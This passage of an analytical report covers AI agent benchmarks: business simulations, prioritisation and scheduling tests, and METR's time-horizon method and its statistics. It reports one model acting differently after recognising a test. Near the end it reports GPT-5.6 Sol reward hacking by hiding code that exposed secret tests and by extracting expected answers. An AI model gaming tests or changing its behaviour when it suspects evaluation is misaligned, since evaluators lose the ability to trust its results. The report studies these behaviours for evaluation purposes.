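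CEO-Bench avoids this problem by using fixed formulas for almost all outcomes, including whether a customer accepts a price. However, its score counts only the cash left on the last day. GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and still came second. That may be a reasonable way to maximise the score, but it would leave a real owner with cash but no business.

Knowing about the test can apparently lower a score as well. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2, remembered from the original paper how the simulator calculates sales, and suspected that supplier closures and customer complaints were staged. 新智元 reports that it placed small orders, bargained weakly, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

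There are hardly any human results to help show what a good balance looks like. One person played the original Vending-Bench for five hours, reached day 67 and finished with $844. For the newer version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page treats this as the level of a skilled human, although it is not a measured result. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench compare agents with simple programs instead of people.

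Without knowing how long these tasks take people, nobody can place them on METR's scale. A simulated year is not a year of human work, and GPT-5.4 got through one in YC-Bench in about 19 minutes.

### Looking inside the run

The comparison programs provide a baseline for judging how much money the agents made. In YC-Bench, the program always accepts the highest-paying contract and assigns all eight employees to it, without checking the client's record. The CEO-Bench program, which sets fixed prices and spends fixed amounts on one group of customers, ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent. That comparison favours the program, though, because Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose the best of 24 versions using the same random seed as in the agents' runs, and the program looks up the best advertising channel in a table that the agents can't see. Its result shows that a simple strategy can make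 money in this market, but not that an agent should easily have found one.

Designers can also change a setting to find out what makes a simulation hard. Removing the competitor from CEO-Bench made it much easier for Sonnet 4.6, so adapting to competition probably accounts for much of the difficulty. Stronger competitors could keep the benchmark useful as agents improve. The scaffold also mattered, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made less money in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding scaffolds, where they took fewer turns per simulated day.

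Logs offer the most direct way to separate good decisions from good luck. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu published every action their agents took. Each simulated week, they also asked the agent to predict its cash balance four weeks later. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors in the first month than three weaker models. These predictions test foresight many times in each run, before an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. They also measured how often an agent's notes contain the word "if", which is a much weaker sign of planning.

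Some newer benchmarks break the final sum down further. *AutoVend* describes one that scores different business skills separately and another that traces gains and losses to particular actions, which is somewhat like giving partial credit for unfinished work. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead adds realism by having agents run real online businesses.

YC-Bench would allow an even more precise test, because the same actions always have the same consequences. A researcher could restart a run from the point where the agent accepted one contract too many, and make it decline. The same simple program would then manage the rest of the year in both versions. The difference between the final balances would be the cost of that decision, at least under that program's management.

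## Setting tasks that test which job an agent does first

A researcher can restart a simulated year to find out what one bad contract cost, which isn't possible with a real working week. If the agent in the lamp launch answers the retailer's questions on Monday and leaves the video until Thursday, the company will see what the answers led to but won't find out what an earlier video would have brought in.

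Prioritisation is harder to test than planning or execution. A program can check that a plan reaches its goal, or that the battery voltage on a form is right, using only what the agent did. Grading a choice between jobs requires knowing what each job was worth, including the ones the agent left undone.

### Four jobs, ten hours of work

Suppose an agent has four jobs and can do only one at a time. It earns a job's full value if it finishes by the deadline, and nothing if it finishes late.

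| Job | Value | Hours needed | Due at hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The jobs take ten hours in total and the last deadline is at hour 8, so at least one has to be late. A needs all of the first four hours. If the agent does A first, C can't be ready before hour 7, which is too late, and if it does C first, A will be late. B and D fit in after either, so the agent has to choose between A and C. The best schedule is A, B and D, which earns 19, compared with 18 for C, B and D.

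An agent that does the shortest jobs first finishes D at hour 1, B at hour 3, C at hour 6 and A at hour 10. It does all four correctly but earns only 9, because C and A are late. It would still get full marks on a benchmark that checked only the quality of the work. Picking one of the 24 possible orders at random would earn more, 12.5 on average.

Suppose C is worth 12. C, B and D then earn 21, and the agent should drop A, although the deadlines and the difficulty of the jobs are unchanged. The best choice changes once C is worth more than 10. If an agent can't tell whether C is worth 9 or 12, it can't work out the best choice by reasoning more carefully, and neither can an examiner. Values in real work are often at least that vague. Answering the retailer's questions may be worth a great deal if the retailer is about to order 500 lamps, but almost nothing if it sends the same questions to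 every manufacturer.

The right choice also depends on which agent does the work, which a single answer key for all agents doesn't account for. If an agent fails at A one time in five, A is worth only 8 points to it on average, and C, B and D become the better choice by one point. The two schedules break even at a 90% success rate.

### Choosing between two jobs

The most direct test so far is Proactivity-Gym, ten simulated scenarios in which Oh and colleagues scored an assistant's timing separately from its work. Each scenario contains one moment when two jobs need the same time, attention or equipment. One will miss its deadline unless the agent deals with it now, while the other can wait for the next opportunity.

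In one scenario, a user called Jordan is buying a computer monitor and has 20 minutes for a phone session. Reviewing the purchase takes ten minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty any time in the next 30 days. The agent should review the purchase now and put off the warranty until Sunday, when Jordan has another session free. Nobody directly asks the agent which job to do first. In some scenarios the user mentions that there is only time for one job, while in others the agent has to find the clash in old messages or a calendar.

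The agent gets credit only if it deals with the urgent job and explicitly postpones the other one. Two language models read the record and judge whether it did. The researchers tested nine models in two or three scaffolds each, with 90 runs per combination. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 62% in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and 41% in Claude Code. No other model scored above 26%.

Those scores are low for such an easy choice, but agents probably pick the wrong job less often than the scores suggest. Across all combinations, agents attended to the urgent job in 44% of runs and explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. An agent that sensibly ignored the warranty that morning fails unless it mentions doing that job later. The researchers also turned reasoning off for the main runs, although this seems to matter less. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 10% without reasoning and 17% with the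 highest setting.

The judging adds noise, since one of the two judges found that agents attended to the urgent job in 57% of runs and the other found 31%. The benchmark also has only ten different choices. If all nine runs of a scenario tended to go the same way, the standard error on Opus's 62% would be about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 if the runs were independent.

A deeper problem with Proactivity-Gym is that the urgent job is always the right one to do first. An agent that always started with the nearest deadline would choose correctly in every scenario, but in the four-job example the same rule fails once C is worth 12. The agent also doesn't have to give anything up, because the warranty can wait until Sunday without any loss. Proactivity-Gym usefully tests whether an agent notices a clash and says what it will do about it, but not whether the agent can tell which job is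 worth more.

Users seem to care about timing. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to judge imagined situations. Participants accepted correct help in only 27% of cases when it competed with work in progress, but accepted overnight help in 98% of cases, even though they would have to correct it in the morning.

### Scheduling with nothing to drop

Two other benchmarks use the word "scheduling" in a narrower sense. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets 200 compound requests, each combining several tasks, such as checking the holiday dates, recommending a destination, planning the trip and arranging a hotel. The agent picks up to ten of 141 tools, then decides which to use at the same time and which have to wait for earlier results. The user wants every part of the request and sets no deadline, so the agent never has to leave anything out.

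On the harder tasks, GLM-4.5 completed 65% of the work. It mostly used one tool at a time and needed 35 rounds and 218 seconds on average. GPT-4o used several tools at once and finished in 77 seconds, but completed only 45%. QwQ-32B often called tools before the information those tools needed was available, and completed 29%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

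Comparing the agents still requires a value judgement. GLM-4.5's completion rate was 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but it took almost three times as long, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the user's time is worth. Xu and colleagues reasonably report completion and speed separately, but their results don't show which agent scheduled better.

*PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the resources explicit. Its 300 workflows consist of tool calls that take up resources such as memory and processor time. A model first has to work out which calls depend on which. It then receives the correct dependencies and must choose a start time for every call without overloading the machine. This separates errors in understanding the job from errors in scheduling it. GPT-5 was the best of eight models at finding dependencies, but its schedules were the slowest.

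When the models weren't told how much of the machine's resources each call would use, they spread the calls out as a precaution. Their schedules took 11 to 13 seconds, longer than the 8.6 seconds for starting every call as early as possible, but they overloaded the machine less. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the figures, its schedules took 9.1 seconds and caused hardly more overload than running one call at a time. The best of several simple scheduling rules did almost exactly as well.

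When somebody has written down every duration and limit, a short program can schedule the work about as well as a good model. An agent that can run code could write that program itself, but finding the durations and limits to put into it is harder.

### Knowing how long a job will take

One of those numbers is how long the agent itself will need. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to predict their own running time on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, then measured it in separate runs without a time limit.

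| Agent | Median prediction | Median running time | Typical error | Predictions that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 83% |

The typical error is the factor by which a prediction misses in either direction. On average, Sol's predictions were about three times too long, while those of the other two were 30% to 40% too long. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

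Errors of this size can change which job an agent chooses. In the four-job example, an agent that expected everything to take three times too long would allow 12 hours for A and nine for C, and reject both as impossible. It would earn 9 from B and D, the same as the agent that starts with the shortest jobs. Even a 30% overestimate would rule out A, which has no time to spare, though the agent could still earn 18 by starting with C.

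AgentTime also provides some evidence on when an agent should stop and move on. The researchers asked agents to work on each task for different lengths of time, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores at the longest and shortest times were the same for nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest for only about a quarter. On most tasks, then, the extra time would have been better used on another job. On one computer-use task, though, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each run involved a single task, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would know which tasks are worth the extra time.

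The choices in all four benchmarks are small, and the designers have settled most of what makes prioritising difficult:

| Benchmark | What the agent decides | What it gives up by choosing well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactivity-Gym | Which of two jobs to do now, from recorded deadlines | Nothing, because the other job can wait |
| TPS-Bench | Which tools to use, and which to use together | Nothing, because the user wants every part |
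| PeakBench | When each tool call starts | Some speed, to avoid overload |
| AgentTime | How long one job will take | Nothing, because there is only one job |

### Judging what is worth doing

Other tests have no deadlines and measure whether a model can recognise or produce work worth doing. Most come from research, where choosing a good question is a large part of the job.

METR added two such tasks in November 2026, along with much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated critiques of philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers didn't consider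 any of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at rating the critiques.

"Useful" is a hard standard to meet, and counting useful designs doesn't distinguish a hopeless design from one that was nearly useful. It can also be hard to tell whether a design failed because the idea was poor or because the model worked it out badly. Failures on the philosophy task are easier to explain because the model only has to judge existing work, but the task is less like what an agent does when it decides how to spend a week.

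A test closer to choosing between jobs would show a model pairs of research proposals and ask which proposal in each pair is better. It would need many pairs. With 100, a model that guesses would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times out of twenty, so a score of 60% would be barely distinguishable from guessing, especially if it was the best of several results.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics. Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates in political science. The graders judged how convincingly each study would answer its question and how much people would learn from the answer.

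Nearly all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design, whereas GPT-4 had won only 9% of those comparisons. The graders found the models' questions much less valuable, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. They may have preferred Snyder's questions on average, but no particular pair had a dependable right answer. The result therefore only weakly supports the view that agents become good at carrying out work before they become good at choosing it. Hall and Myers leave open whether models are bad at judging what matters or whether "quality" is too vague a target.

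However, Hall and Myers mention an October 2026 analysis in which P-Zero claims that models' ability to direct their own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Hall and Myers describe AI research as a much cleaner field than politics, which may explain why their own result was worse. But METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the difference between fields can't explain that, since designing evaluations is also AI research. Depending on which test they trust, forecasters could conclude that models already choose better than experts or still choose worse. They won't have a reliable trend to project until someone runs the same models on both kinds of test.

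### Where the right answer comes from

An answer key for prioritisation can come from a calculation, from experts or from what happened afterwards.

Calculating the best order takes the least work. A program can instantly check all 24 possible orders of four jobs, and even ten jobs have only about 3.6 million. A designer can make as many new versions of the task as they like by changing the numbers.

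Checking the key by hand is also feasible. PeakBench reports that people checked the dependencies in about 100 workflows, taking four or five minutes on each, and that 94% matched the best structure. At that speed, checking all 300 workflows would take 20 to 25 hours, although the paper considers a full manual check impractical. If the same error rate holds throughout, a full check would correct about 18 faulty workflows, which seems well worth the time.

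The weakness of a calculated key is that it depends on values the designer chose. If the agent can see that C is worth 9, the test is mostly arithmetic that the agent could do with a few lines of code. If the agent has to guess the values, it can lose marks for disagreeing with the designer, like the agents in TREK that failed to guess what a family wanted from a hotel.

An answer key based on expert agreement includes a judgement about value and can be used for work without a numerical result, but it costs more. If three experts each spent 15 minutes on each of 100 pairs of research proposals, the total would be 75 hours, or $7,500 at $100 an hour. That is still modest for a benchmark, and a bigger problem is that experts disagree.

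Some disagreement between experts is tolerable, but it makes a model's score harder to interpret. Suppose two experts each pick the better proposal 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 77% of pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would match either expert only 87% of the time, because it would be marked wrong on the 13% of pairs where that expert was mistaken. Using several experts per pair reduces this problem if their mistakes are independent. It doesn't help if they share a preference for familiar topics, or if they have no common idea of a good question, as seems to have happened with Hall and Myers' graders.

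The later outcome is hard to use as an answer key, even though it is what an employer cares about, because the employer sees only the outcome of the job the agent chose. If the agent did job A and earned 10, the accounts don't show what job C would have earned. To find out, somebody has to do both jobs, which removes the conflict that made the choice necessary.

Luck also makes an agent's choices harder to score, because a good choice can turn out badly. If the better of two jobs produced the better result 60% of the time, an agent that always chose correctly would appear right in only 60% of cases. A tester would need about 200 pairs, with both jobs done in each, to have a good chance of telling that agent from a coin toss. The 666 AgentTime runs without a time limit cost about $10,000 in model access, or $15 each, so 400 jobs of that size would cost around $6,000. At the $1,000 a run that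 Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for realistic tasks, they would cost $400,000. If the jobs were research proposals, the tester would also have to wait months.

A company can get partial evidence from its own work by tossing a coin to choose between jobs that look about equally good. After enough tosses, it would learn whether answering retailers earns more on average than making videos. The agent would still have to decide whether a particular retailer is worth answering that day.

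Restarting a simulation avoids much of this expense, but the designer still sets the jobs' values through the simulator's rules. Restarting also captures the jobs' effect on everything that comes later, which a list of four fixed values leaves out.

### Making the agent work out the values

The most practical approach for someone building a benchmark now is probably to calculate the answer key but leave each job's value out of the instructions. The agent would get the four jobs along with old orders, emails and a calendar, and would have to estimate the values from them. Experts would estimate the values from the same material without seeing the designer's numbers. If their estimates produced a different best schedule from the answer key, the designer would have to rewrite or discard the task.

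The margin in the original example is too small for this, because an expert who valued C at 11 instead of 9 would reverse the answer. A better task would have two versions that differ in one piece of evidence, such as an email from the retailer. In one version, C would be worth about 4, and A, B and D would be the best choice by six points. In the other, C would be worth about 16, and C, B and D would be the best choice by six points. Reasonable people can then disagree somewhat about the values and still agree on what to do.

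The agent would pass only if it chose correctly in both versions. An agent that always starts with the nearest deadline would begin with A and fail the second version, while one that always starts with the shortest job would fail the first. A random order would earn the maximum in both versions about once in 72 tries. The designer could also have marketing send three reminders about D, the least valuable job in both versions, to see whether the agent does whatever people ask for most often.

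If three experts each spent 20 minutes on each version, a hundred such pairs would take 200 hours of expert time and cost about $20,000 at $100 an hour. Before each run, the agent should record its estimates of what every job is worth and how long it will take. If it valued C correctly but still started with the wrong job, it chose badly. If its schedule was the best one for its own mistaken estimates, it misread the evidence.

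## Grading difficulty by how long the work takes a person

Counting blocks, as in PlanBench, or game actions, as in HeroBench, ranks tasks by difficulty only within one benchmark. METR grades a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts a one-minute lookup and a two-day debugging job on the same scale. An agent's time horizon is its position on that scale, and METR's chart shows how fast horizons have changed since 2019.

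### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

The suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR gets from these tasks to a time horizon in five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. There are typically about four attempts per task, according to two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
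2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's figure.
3. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
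5. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon in the same unit. The slope b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The difference log2 h − log2 t is the number of times t has to double to reach h. If t equals h, the difference is zero and P is 50%.

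METR picks the h and b that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. Similar tasks count for less, so a task from a family of 16 has a quarter of the weight of a task that is the only one in its family.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.4. A three-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the part of the formula after the minus sign is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, P is 1/1.45, or 69%. Other lengths work the same way:

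| Human time | Doublings needed to reach 12 hours | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 minutes | 4 | 83% |
| 3 hours | 2 | 69% |
| 12 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 48 hours | −2 | 31% |

The curve is fairly flat, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon should still fail about one in six attempts at 45-minute tasks. The last row is an extrapolation, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

The human times also come from contractors who know nothing about a project before they start. METR therefore compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks professionals who do equivalent work every day would probably be faster. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a day and a half of an experienced employee's time.

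### How agents outgrew the tasks

The method dates from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper found that the time a task took a person strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. The leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

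By the end of that year the best models were solving many of the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty.

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
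| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number of those that METR had timed with people fell by one, and the other 26 have estimated times. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old results for models released before 2023, but progress looked faster over the later periods. The new suite lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a forecaster who relies on the recent trend is also relying on METR's choice of tasks.

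The added long tasks helped for only a few weeks. METR described the expanded suite as already "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly resamples the tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time. The upper end is over 12 times the lower end, equivalent to about 13 months of progress if horizons doubled every 3.6 months.

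The interval is so wide because the curve needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

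A further problem arose in June, when METR (2026) ran the suite on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the agent hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended work. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs. Counting them as failures may underrate an agent that could have done the task honestly, but counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do.

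METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. Many of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones by METR's estimates, and some are more open-ended. The horizon is still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits The Information for the figures. (Both articles give the original chart's doubling time as four months. The 2025 paper found seven, and four is closer to the later estimates for the period since 2023.)

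The new figures fit the old ones reasonably well. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was in use. The fit is only mildly reassuring, because the two suites contain different tasks and the February figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

### Why long tasks are scarce

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $100 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $16,000. METR would want 300 tasks per length to measure very high reliability. For 40-hour tasks, that would cost $4.8 million, not including the cost of running agents. Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, but METR's method doesn't use them to estimate how long a task takes.

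Finding qualified people to do long tasks is also hard. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They could fit a two-hour task into an evening, but a 40-hour task would mean a week away from their jobs. Some tasks in the suite have no measured time, either because nobody chose to attempt them or because everyone who tried failed.

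Agents keep improving while a team builds the tasks. If the team needed six months to write the tasks, check the scoring and time people on them, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, horizons would more than triple before the team finished. Even if the longest tasks were three times the best agent's horizon at the start, they would be shorter than its horizon by the end. In March, Cotra expected METR to struggle to make software tasks that could keep up with agents through the end of the year.

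An expert can estimate a task's length in much less time than it takes to measure it, but the estimate is less accurate. On tasks with both estimates and measured times, METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of about four of the true length. For a task estimated at 40 hours, that range runs from 10 to 160 hours. A single timed attempt isn't much better, with 80% falling within a factor of about three. Averaging several attempts narrows the range considerably. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases.

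A builder who can't afford four people per task could time people on a random fifth of the long tasks and use those times to correct the experts' estimates for the rest. This would help with errors that the experts share, which don't cancel over many tasks the way random errors partly do. If experts tend to estimate that long tasks take twice as long as they really do, the horizons of the strongest agents will be overstated by about the same factor.

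### How much the result depends on the analysis

Because the suite has so few long tasks, small statistical choices can change the estimated horizons. In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable changes, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

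| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None (the corrected method) | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

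In the second row, Opus 4.6 has a shorter horizon despite a better record. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve has to be flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shrinks. This is a flaw in the method, because failing easy tasks shouldn't add three hours to an agent's horizon.

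Using one slope for all models reduces the problem. Of the curves METR tried, the single-slope curve best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A forecaster who needs one number for Opus 4.6 would probably do better with about eight hours than with 12.

The public tasks made a difference mainly because they include five optimisation problems from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between none and half. The improvement raises the suspicion that Opus 4.6 was trained on the public solutions, but Anthropic told METR that it was not, and the model is generally strong at optimisation. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the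 result.

Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be ones whose estimates are too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. Its best guess is that removing the errors would shorten the horizon by roughly 30%, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

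Most of the alternatives shorten recent horizons but stay within the published interval. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

#### Uneven steps

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026. They estimated how difficulty rises with human time by fitting a flexible curve, shared by 26 models, to the results on the same 228 tasks.

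The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task in that range that takes a person ten times longer is hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The reanalysis's curve made better predictions for tasks that weren't used to fit it. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curve nearly matched METR's. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier models more than those for the latest ones. Forecasts would be more seriously affected if difficulty also rose unevenly with human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between a week and a month of human work, a slightly better model could quadruple its horizon, but if it rose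 steeply there, horizons could stall while models kept improving.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent and had the success rates that the curve predicts. With a fixed budget, a builder would usually learn more about the horizon by adding tasks than by adding attempts.

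#### Errors that cancel in the trend

In a third check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined only the human times. METR treats these times as exact, although many are based on a few attempts or an estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. An error shared by all the human times, and as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

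For example, suppose two models have horizons of six and 12 hours, and METR then discovers that all its human times are twice as long as they should be. The horizons become three and six hours, but the second is still one doubling above the first. The trend changes only if the percentage error varies with task length.

ErnestScribbler names one such error that the available data can't rule out: more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

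METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look too short. This has the opposite effect to METR's adjustment for random errors, and the two might roughly cancel.

The stable doubling time is encouraging for forecasters, but the check covers only the human times. The switch from the original suite to version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, twice as much as any change ErnestScribbler tried. METR's choice of tasks therefore affects the trend more than the accuracy of its timings does.

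### Is human time the right scale?

These checks are meant to measure human time better, but they still use it as the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale. To say that a model was a big leap, or that progress is exponential, one needs a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Hours of human work are related to capability, but equal increases in hours need not mean equal gains in capability. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is a good example of this.

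METR calls the time a task takes a person "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard the task is for a model. METR still uses this measure because it predicts models' success on METR's tasks, and because people understand hours better than an abstract score. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of valuable work.

That is a fair defence of the time horizon as a practical tool, but it doesn't really answer Lewis, because a scale can predict which tasks an agent will pass even if its steps are uneven. Human time also predicts success poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own study of video understanding, where human time had little to do with success, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of office work.

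Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for the chart. Their method also gives each model an ability score, based on its results across the whole suite, but doesn't convert that score into hours. After rescaling, these scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. The steady rise therefore isn't just a product of converting ability into hours, though ability scores have no natural unit either. For a forecaster, "the horizon has doubled" is best read as a statement about which software tasks agents can do, not as a measure of how much more capable they have become.

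#### Work that a team can share

Cotra raises a different doubt about tasks that take weeks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month of work is easier to divide, and a project of several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. There may be few tasks that are long in the way that METR intends. If so, a horizon of a thousand hours would mean little.

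A METR colleague of Cotra's has proposed grading such work by how long a large team would need. This can distinguish between projects that would take one person the same time. For example, if a 400-hour project splits into ten separate 40-hour parts, ten people can finish it in a week. If each step of another 400-hour project depends on the one before, extra people hardly help and the work takes ten weeks. Measuring team time with real teams would be even more expensive than timing individuals, so most of the figures would have to be estimates.

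If every large project could be split cleanly into smaller tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project. Dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

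That two-month task would consist mostly of planning and prioritisation, that is, deciding what the parts are, which to do first and which to drop if time runs short. An agent's horizon on the individual parts is poor evidence that it can make those decisions.

### Forty hours without a choice

METR's original tasks require few decisions about priorities. They are self-contained, the instructions make clear what counts as success, and a program checks the result. This is fair to people and agents, who get the same information, but it means the agent never has to weigh one job against another. The agent may still have to choose which fault to fix first or how long to try an approach, but a pass or fail for the whole task doesn't show whether it chose well.

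Suppose a company wants to rewrite its online lamp shop in a new programming language, and the old site shows exactly how every page should behave. This could take a skilled person 40 hours, about as long as the lamp launch, so METR's scale would rate the two jobs as equally difficult. An agent could finish the rewrite by working steadily through the pages, but for the launch it has to realise that the safety label is more urgent than the video.

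Even within software, an agent's horizon depends heavily on how precisely the work is specified. When Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler. If precise instructions can multiply the horizon by eight or more, an agent that has to work out the goal may have a horizon far below the published one.

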